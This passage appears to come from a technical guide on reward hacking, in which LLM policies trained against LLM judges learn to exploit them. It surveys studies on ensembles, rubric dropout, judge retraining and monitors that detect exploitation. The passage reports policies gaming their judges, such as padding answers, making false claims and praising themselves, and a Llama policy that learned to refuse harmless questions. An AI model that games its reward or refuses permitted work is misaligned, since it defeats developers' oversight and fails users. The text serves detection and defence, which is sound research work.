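A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers doesn't predict what happens in training. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained on it still exploited it. The last judge agreed less than either of the judges that didn't reason, yet the policies trained on it kept gaining. Size also mattered. Policies trained on a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters got worse over time, though less severely than those trained on a judge of the same size that didn't reason.

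A KL penalty didn't stop the Llama policy from exploiting the largest non-reasoning judge at any of the four strengths tried, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. These penalties may have been too weak. A judge could easily overrate a bad answer by three points on a scale from 0 to 9. Under the calculation at the start of this section, keeping a one-in-a-million answer of that kind from dominating the policy's output would require a penalty above 0.2. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales the scores before applying the penalty.

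gpt-oss-120b's scores don't establish that developers should use reasoning judges that have learned from a strong model, because the Llama policy had fooled gpt-oss-120b. When policies exploited flaws in the judges that didn't reason, gpt-oss-120b's scores fell because it didn't share those flaws. The judges that imitated its reasoning probably picked up some of its weaknesses too, so a policy that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. Longer reasoning and imitation may have made the exploits transfer better without improving the answers.

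The slow rise before step 700 could still include real improvement. Grades from humans or an unrelated judge would help show whether it does. The falling scores are in one way the better outcome for a developer, because they give a warning.

Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute. A full training run used 32 A100s for the policy and 32 for the judge over about five days, or roughly 7,700 GPU hours.

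### Does the policy want a high score?

AI safety researchers have debated a more general version of this problem since 2022. For example, two agents might write discharge summaries, one to help patients understand their treatment and the other to get the highest score from the judge. At first they behave alike, because writing a clear summary is the easiest way to get a high score. As the second agent gets better at predicting the judge, it finds summaries that score 10 but help nobody, and its goal gives it every reason to use them.

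According to this argument, nobody should build an agent that is trained against a judge. The agent can gain the most where the judge is most wrong, so one part of the system searches for flaws that another part is supposed to avoid. Simplifying the task doesn't solve the problem, because even an agent that only has to pick five flowers could look for ways to convince the judge that it has picked them when it hasn't. A smarter judge may not solve it either. Judging an answer is often easier than generating one, but that advantage can disappear when the agent designs its answers to mislead the judge.

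An agent is more likely to exploit its judge the more widely it searches. If it compares three sensible plans, it will rarely find one that badly misleads the judge, but a search of every possible plan will find one if it exists. Supporters of this argument would therefore have the agent pursue the goal itself rather than a high score from the judge.

They explicitly exclude judges that are only part of the training process. Rewards shape a policy's behavior without necessarily making reward its goal. If people rate a simulated robot's attempts at a backflip, for example, the robot may learn to do backflips rather than to seek high ratings.

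Critics reply that the problem then arises during training instead. If the judge mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds, the agent may learn to pursue pictures of diamonds. They also point out that a judge only has to be good enough that the particular agent it judges can't find its errors. One practical advantage of an agent that follows a judge is that people can change its behavior later by correcting the judge.

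The experiments support parts of both positions. Best-of-n is the simplest system that maximizes a judge's score, and its results fit the claim about wide searches. Picking from a few answers usually helps, but Huang and colleagues found that picking from 8,192 with a poor judge lowered accuracy on math problems.

The Llama policy's behavior supports the critics. After training it ran without a judge, yet it kept writing text that was effective only because it misled one, so using the judge only in training didn't prevent exploitation. The policy may not have had any goal of fooling anyone, since training reinforces whatever scores well. The experiment doesn't show whether the policy had learned a bad habit or was pursuing high scores. A policy with a bad habit would keep using the same trick after the developer fixed the judge, whereas one pursuing high scores would look for a new trick.

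A policy can still improve when its judge makes mistakes. Policies trained on randomly reversed test results or leaky test suites learned to write better programs. The danger comes from errors that the policy can find and repeatedly exploit. In one case, a judge gave low scores to a whole category of answers, which taught Llama to refuse questions about former capitals.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a model that helps to train or check another is more likely to be exploited if it supplies the training signal than if the training pursues a goal largely independent of its output. The risk also grows with the trained system's abilities and the computation available to it.

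### Using several judges at once

One of the earlier remedies was to train several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five judges. One takes the mean of their scores, one takes the lowest score, and one subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$r(x,y) = \text{mean}_i\, r_i(x,y) - \lambda\, \text{var}_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

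Suppose five judges score an honest summary and one with a misleading phrase that fools only the fifth judge:

| Summary | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.2 | 6 | 6.1 |
| With the misleading phrase | 6, 6, 5, 6, 9 | 6.4 | 5 | 5.5 |

The mean favors the misleading summary, because a single large error is enough to raise it. The other two methods favor the honest one.

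Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their reference judge had seven billion, and most of the other judges had 44 million. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

With best-of-n, using the lowest score in an ensemble of judges or penalizing disagreement among them did not lead to overoptimization, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. Using the mean score did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single judge, the ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

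In PPO training, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single judge, stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement.

These five judges were trained from the same model on the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples, so they probably shared many errors. The Llama policy's strategy misled judges from two families, and it isn't clear that adding more language models would have stopped it. Running five judges also takes five times as much computation as running one, which is manageable for small reward models but burdensome for judges that reason.

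### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study concluding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for exploitation. For judges that use rubrics, it proposes a remedy that takes less compute. Many rubrics include general items such as "well organized". A policy that learns to begin every answer with a tidy list may satisfy this item on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

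With rubric dropout, the program leaves a random 30 to 50% of the rubric's items out of the score at each training step. It leaves out the same items for all the answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still checks every item in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

Dropping items at random doesn't change which answers get more reward on average, but it makes the reward for relying on one item less dependable. Let $f$ be the share of items dropped, $w_k$ the weight of item $k$, and $\delta_k$ the difference between an answer's result on that item and the group's average. If the program drops each item independently, the answer's lead over the group, before any rescaling, has

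$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one summary leads by three points on a single item, and another leads by one point on each of three items. When half the items are dropped at random, both still lead by 1.5 points on average. The variance of the lead is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so the policy gets a steadier signal from being better in several ways. Yang and colleagues treat this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

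They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows its scores for the policy with eight billion parameters:

| Training | Highest score in 600 steps | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the items dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
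| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the items dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Even in the better science run with dropout, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping at the peak would have helped much more, since the best version trained on the full rubric scored ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't measure quality often enough to find the peak.

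The results came from one run per setting, and the best share of items to drop varied with the model and subject. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the items did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the items that best separated the policy's answers also made results worse, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those same items. Dropping similar items together worked better than dropping them independently. If only "well organized" is dropped, for example, "clear headings" can still reward the same trick.

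### Stopping and asking an expert again

All these methods are meant to get more out of information the judge already has. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, instead gave the judge new information during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research, using another copy of the same model as the judge for each. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, who would be too slow and expensive to grade every answer.

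They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 grades and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They counted these gains as 100% and measured what share of them other methods achieved with fewer expert grades.

Training on a fixed judge achieved very little for stories, even though the researchers regularly checked the policy with the expert and used the last version before its score fell. They then tried updating the judge's prompt:

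1. The expert writes detailed feedback on some of the policy's current answers.
2. A language model turns the feedback into a new rubric for the judge.
3. The policy trains on the judge's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades about 100 new answers. If its average score hasn't clearly fallen, training continues with the same rubric. Otherwise the process returns to the first step.

In another version, the researchers fine-tuned the judge every few hundred steps to reproduce the expert's feedback on the latest answers, whether or not the policy had begun to overoptimize.

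| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with updated prompts | Up to 35% | Up to 35% |
| Judge fine-tuned on new feedback | 80 to 100% | 100% |

Updating the judge's prompt used 30 to 50 times fewer expert grades than training on the expert directly, but for research plans it was no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Most of the improvement came before the first update. By then the policy had changed, and a new rubric usually couldn't restore the judge's original agreement with the expert. Overoptimization was also hard to undo, which is a reason to keep earlier versions of the policy.

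Fine-tuning the judge worked much better. It achieved the full gain with a third of the expert grades for stories and a tenth for research plans. For stories, it achieved about 80% of the gain with as few as a twentieth of the grades.

The expert's written comments were essential. A judge that learned only from the expert's numerical scores agreed with the expert again after each update, but the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps every time. A judge that learned only from the comments did as well as one that also saw the scores. Comments may help because, unlike scores, they explain what is wrong with an answer, and the judge can apply that explanation to new answers.

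Ye and Benton also derive a simple estimate of whether the next training step will help. If the judge gives answer $y$ an advantage of $A(x,y)$, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\,A(x,y)\big]$$

where $\eta$ depends on the step size. Take four summaries with advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If the doctors give them 3, 5, 4 and 7, the average product is +1.4 and the next step should help. If they give them 6, 5, 4 and 3, it is about −1.05 and the step should do harm. A clean measurement takes about a thousand expert grades, though, and the estimate only covers small steps. In some later rounds the judge still agreed with the expert to some extent while the expert's scores fell.

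This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can keep a judge useful throughout training. An important weakness is that the same expert model supplied the feedback and measured the results, so a policy that learned to mislead it would seem to have achieved the full gain. The Llama policy showed that a small model can mislead a much larger one. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

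The method still needs a lot of expert time. The smallest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 graded answers and added 1,500 in each round. At five minutes per summary, the hospital's doctors would spend 250 hours on the first batch and 125 on each later one. That makes little sense for fifty letters a day, but it might for a company selling the same system to a thousand hospitals.

### Training the judge along with the policy

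A developer could also train the judge and the policy together without a human expert. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* with a critic whose comments the policy uses to revise its answers, as in the method by Jin and colleagues. The critic earns a reward if it finds a real weakness, the policy follows its advice, and that aspect of the answer improves. The policy then trains with DPO to prefer revisions that improved on the original answers.

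Alternately training the critic and the policy for three rounds raised the policy's score on WritingBench, a test of creative and practical writing, from 72.3 to 76.7. Training the critic only once, before the policy, gave a score of 76.0. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, three students preferred the policy trained with the updated critic on 36 prompts and the other policy on 5.

The policy's weaknesses change as it learns, so it makes sense to update the critic too. A critic trained for the policy it was advising also helped more than one trained for a smaller model. But the experiment doesn't test resistance to exploitation, because the same frozen judge, gpt-oss-120b, rewarded the critic and compared the revisions. If the critic and the policy had found a way to mislead the judge, updating the critic would have helped them do so more effectively. The students' preferences suggest that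 this didn't happen in three rounds. The Llama policy needed at least 700 steps to find its strategy, so a longer run would be a better test.

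## Testing whether a policy has improved or has learned to fool its judge

The judge's score rises during training whether the policy is writing better answers or exploiting the judge. To tell which, a developer needs evidence that played no part in the training. A practical test has five steps:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts and at least one reference judge. Don't train on them or use them to tune the judge.
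2. Collect answers to these prompts from the base policy, the judge itself (if it can write), best-of-n and the trained policy, and have the reference judge score them all.
3. Save a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals, and plot the scores from the training judge and the reference judge for each one.
4. Read answers from early, middle and late checkpoints.
5. Break the results down by category.

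The second step shows whether a developer could have achieved the same gains more easily without training. If doctors approve 60% of the base policy's summaries, 71% of the trained policy's and 73% of those the judge picks from eight base-policy samples, the policy has improved, but the hospital didn't need to train it. If the developer uses the reference scores from the third step to choose a checkpoint, the final figure should come from fresh prompts, as when choosing $n$.

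### Keeping the evaluation separate

Evaluations leak in ordinary ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read the answer key because their file system still held the results of earlier evaluations. The same project tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code repositories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. A developer therefore can't use the same labels to tune a judge and to measure how good it is.

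Other studies also support using a reference judge from another company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found family-linked preferences in judges from all four model families it tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, because judge and model make the same mistakes. It advises checking a judge against known answers separately for each model it grades. For the hospital, this means checking the reference judge on the trained policy's summaries as well as the base policy's.

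### Looking for likely exploits before training

A developer can also test for known tricks in advance. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply how often the policy produces a flawed pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With the 256 answers in each of their training steps, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes half the time would earn about 2.6 rewards per step. One that appears in only 0.1% of answers but passes 90% of the time would earn about 0.2, so the policy should find the first one sooner.

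Researchers trained a small model on math problems against seven judges, some of which accepted a lone opening bracket as a correct answer. The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest product came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

The researchers had to plant these patterns by fine-tuning, because the original policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. The method also covers only patterns that somebody has thought of, and it predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one. Still, the check takes little work. The hospital could count how often the base policy claims that a doctor has checked the summary, add that claim to a hundred other summaries, and see how often their scores rise.

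### Weak and strong judges against a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test so far in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel used the same rubrics to grade the policy's answers to the same 300 test questions.

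The *exploitation rate* measures how much of the policy's latest progress the panel rejects. Let $N$ be 1 if the training judge accepts a rubric item now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject the item now. With $w$ as the item's weight, the rate over all questions and items is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

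For example, suppose the training judge newly accepts four items, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. The whole panel rejects the item with weight 3, and two of its members reject one of the items with weight 1. Only unanimous rejections count, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. (Lyu and colleagues use the same name for something else, the share of all outputs that follow a known pattern, are wrong and pass the judge.)

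| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge was about the same in medicine when the researchers used policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

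The rate covers only the newest gains, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's score is false. By the panel's scores, the medical policy trained on the weak judge rose from 24.6 to about 38 out of 100, then slipped to 36. Although it exploited its judge, it still met the rubric much better than the base policy did. The rate can also rise because real progress slows. If 40 new items are wrong and 60 are right, the rate is 40%. If only 20 are right, the rate rises to 67%, although the policy exploits the judge no more than before. A developer should look at the counts too.

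HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, provided an outside check. With the weak judge in training, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The paper says the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss works out to 19% from its reported scores. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

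To find out how the training judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 wrongly accepted items. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a requirement, such as naming a drug but not its dose. In 35%, the judge accepted something that the answer only implied or didn't fully support. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different claim, or an answer that was only on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The hospital could reduce the first kind of error by splitting "gives each drug and its dose" into two items.

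The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored 79 to 81 against labels from medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80, so it was about as accurate as the models checking it, and some of the 15 to 28% may be the panel's errors. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, is firmer because it scored only 75 to 76. Each setting also had only one training run.

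### When the rubric itself is the problem

The panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, so it couldn't detect anything the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the same three models compare whole answers without a rubric. For the medical policy trained on the strong judge, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

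| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing every way a discharge summary can mislead a patient is much harder than listing what a good one should contain. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

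The comparison without rubrics was not neutral, though, because the judges were told to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. They also had to rate conciseness separately before giving an overall rating. On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. No doctors compared the answers, so it isn't certain that the base model's were better. Still, the disagreement shows that a developer can't rely on the rubric score alone, even from a strong judge.

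### A check that needs no outside judge

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how close the policy's ordinary answers are to those it writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the probability that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in the prompt, and again without it.
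3. Take the difference between the two log-probabilities, divide by the number of tokens, and average over all the answers.

For an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\Big]$$

The gap is normally negative. If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap is $\log(0.4/0.5)$, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 45%, the gap narrows to about −0.11. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it.

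Within each run, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and level off together will correlate strongly, so the timing is better evidence. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's own score kept rising until near the end, so it was no help in deciding when to stop.

The signal would fail if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the gap could then narrow without the policy improving. The researchers had the panel grade those answers in both runs with the weak judge and found that their quality was stable. They also ruled out longer answers as the cause of the narrowing, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing. But the gap can't reveal a bad rubric. Under the strong judge, it kept narrowing even though the judges without rubrics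 preferred the base model. Measuring the gap also requires a rubric and access to the policy's probabilities.

In the same check, the untrained base model scored 75 on medical questions with the rubric in its prompt, about twice the highest score that training on the weak judge achieved without the rubric. Those rubrics gave away much of the answer because they contained many of the expected facts, and a real user wouldn't supply one. But the hospital could use one general rubric for every letter, which is another reason to put the rubric in the base policy's prompt when comparing methods.

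### Finding out when exploitation began

In real training, nobody knows exactly when a policy starts to exploit its judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known flaw to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on the score of an ordinary judge plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as a particular word or an answer's praise of itself. They used the score without the bonus as the reference.

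The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the first step where two measures both passed set thresholds, the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often. Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then also reinforced the feature.

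They then gave an AI agent the training logs, which included the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics but no information about the bonus. The agent could run its own analyses and compare checkpoints. A simpler monitor looked at samples from 16 steps, one at a time.

| Planted preference | Onset (step) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, following instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |
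| Certain words, following instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format, following instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Certain words, medicine | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Friendly tone, medicine | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Self-praise, medicine | 460 | 454 | Missed |

The agent did better because a single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless. The ending becomes suspicious only when hardly any answers have it at step 50 and most have it at step 150. The agent's analysis cost about five cents per run, but it sometimes identified the wrong trick, such as padding in the run that rewarded a friendly tone. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent raises false alarms. The two runs without exploitation would have been a good test of that.

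The hospital's staff could use the same approach by picking a suspicious feature, counting how often it appears at five or six checkpoints, and then reading more closely around the point where it starts to spread. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough. An early version of the agent did this and dated one onset to step 631 instead of 116.

General benchmarks may not show that a policy has learned to fool its judge. The policy trained to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below the untrained model's 42.8, and its score on the general benchmark Arena-Hard also fell. But in the instruction-following run, the same preference lowered the policy's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7 and left its Arena-Hard score almost unchanged.

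### Tasks that have no honest answer

A developer can also test a rubric without training anything. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to say that the support is missing. Each task has a list of claims that an answer may and may not make. One model writes a rubric from the question and documents, and a second writes an answer designed to score highly on it. A third scores this answer and an honest one with the rubric. The rubric fails if a fourth model finds that the second model's answer breaks the list's rules and that answer still scores at least as high as the honest one.

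One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the documents didn't give one. A generated rubric gave full marks on one item for "0.0%", because no trials existed. The answer with this figure scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8 to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 especially hard tasks, they failed 36 to 98% of the time, while rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims never failed. A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced one model's failures on the hard tasks from 67% to 49%. Two other models improved less, possibly by chance.

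The measured failure rate depends heavily on which model does the checking. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the fourth model, which does the checking, the failure rate was 33% with one model, 76% with another and 67% with a third. The test also uses an attacker that can read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover the rubric's weaknesses through the scores. A failure therefore shows that an exploit exists, but training may not find it.

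The hospital could make its own version by deleting the dose from twenty letters. If the judge rates a summary with an invented dose above one that says the dose is missing, the hospital should fix the rubric first. It also needs twenty complete letters as controls, because a rubric that rewards any summary for saying the dose is missing would pass the first test. Qin and colleagues include 48 answerable tasks for this reason.

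### Averages that hide a loss

A policy can improve on average while failing completely on one kind of prompt, as Llama did with the capitals of former states. Suppose 5% of the hospital's letters concern insulin, and training lowers the share of good summaries from 90% to 10% for those letters but raises it from 80% to 85% for the rest. The overall share would still rise from 80.5% to 81.3%.

A random sample of 200 letters would include only about ten on insulin. It is better to draw perhaps 40 letters from each important category, report each category's result separately, and weight the results by the categories' real frequencies only for the overall average.

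Comparing results by category of rubric item can also help. In their work on rubric dropout, Yang and colleagues trained a science policy on the full rubric and found that its answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all ran to the length limit. This policy met 14 percentage points fewer of the items that asked for a comparison than a policy trained with about half the items dropped, but only four points fewer of the items that asked for an example.

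### Reading the results

The table assumes that the developer has plotted the scores by checkpoint and compared the final policy with the base policy.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What it doesn't prove | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and reference scores both rise | Real improvement | That the two judges don't share a weakness | Have people compare a sample |
| Only the training score rises | The policy is learning the judge's preferences | That the policy is worse than the base policy | Compare the checkpoint at the reference peak with best-of-n |
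| The training score rises and the reference score falls | Exploitation | Which of the judge's errors is responsible | Read answers on which the judges disagree; go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Scores with a rubric rise, but judges without one prefer the base policy | The rubric leaves something out | That the judges without a rubric are right | Have experts compare whole answers |
| All automatic scores rise, but people disagree | A weakness shared by all the judges | That the people are right about facts they can't check | Ask experts, and find out what they object to |
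| The average holds and one category collapses | The policy has learned a rule that is too broad | That it has lost the ability | Check the judge's verdicts in that category |
| Neither score rises | Too many tied scores, or little room to improve | That the judge is useless | Count the ties; try best-of-n |

The third pattern is more informative than a large gap between the scores. Yang and colleagues point out that if a judge is always too generous or too strict, its whole curve shifts, but this constant bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The reference judge's errors could still change as the policy's style changes, so somebody has to read the answers. If the training judge also changes during the run, the developer can repeat the run with that judge frozen to see whether its changes are the cause, as *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) does for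 image generators.

The first pattern is the hardest to interpret, because adding more judges provides less protection than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\phi$, they are worth about as much as

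$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. At the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth 1.7 judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even judges of two different kinds, from different vendors, tended to make the same mistakes. An exploit can therefore fool the whole panel, and the Llama policy that refused harmless requests did fool its reference judge.

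### When people have to check

If all the evidence comes from language models, people should check it before anyone relies on the policy. Human checks are also needed when judges with a rubric disagree with those without one, or when the policy has adopted a style the judges haven't seen before.

A small comparison using human labels can settle which policy people prefer. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the base policy on 13.3%. The human majority preferred them on 50.7% and 8.7%, and called more pairs ties. Judges often pick a winner in close pairs that people call ties. Of the 75 disagreements in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), 51 were pairs that people had called ties. In the other 24, which were 6% of all pairs, people and the judge had opposite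 preferences. Human labels can still change the size of a difference, as they did in Bhatnagar's image experiment.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) offers a good protocol. Three people rated 150 responses without knowing which model had written them, how long it had trained or how the judge had scored them. The judge agreed with the raters nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but it tended to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than the raters did. The researchers therefore used the judge to track changes in harm during training, not its absolute level.

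The hospital's doctors could grade 150 summaries in the same way. They should spend part of their time on summaries the judges disagree about, where errors are easiest to find. They should spend the rest on a random sample, since only a random sample can reveal mistakes all the judges share. If the random sample contains 100 summaries and none has a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the usual 95% bound. At fifty letters a day, that rate would mean three dangerous summaries every two days, so the doctors should keep checking a few letters after the policy is in use.
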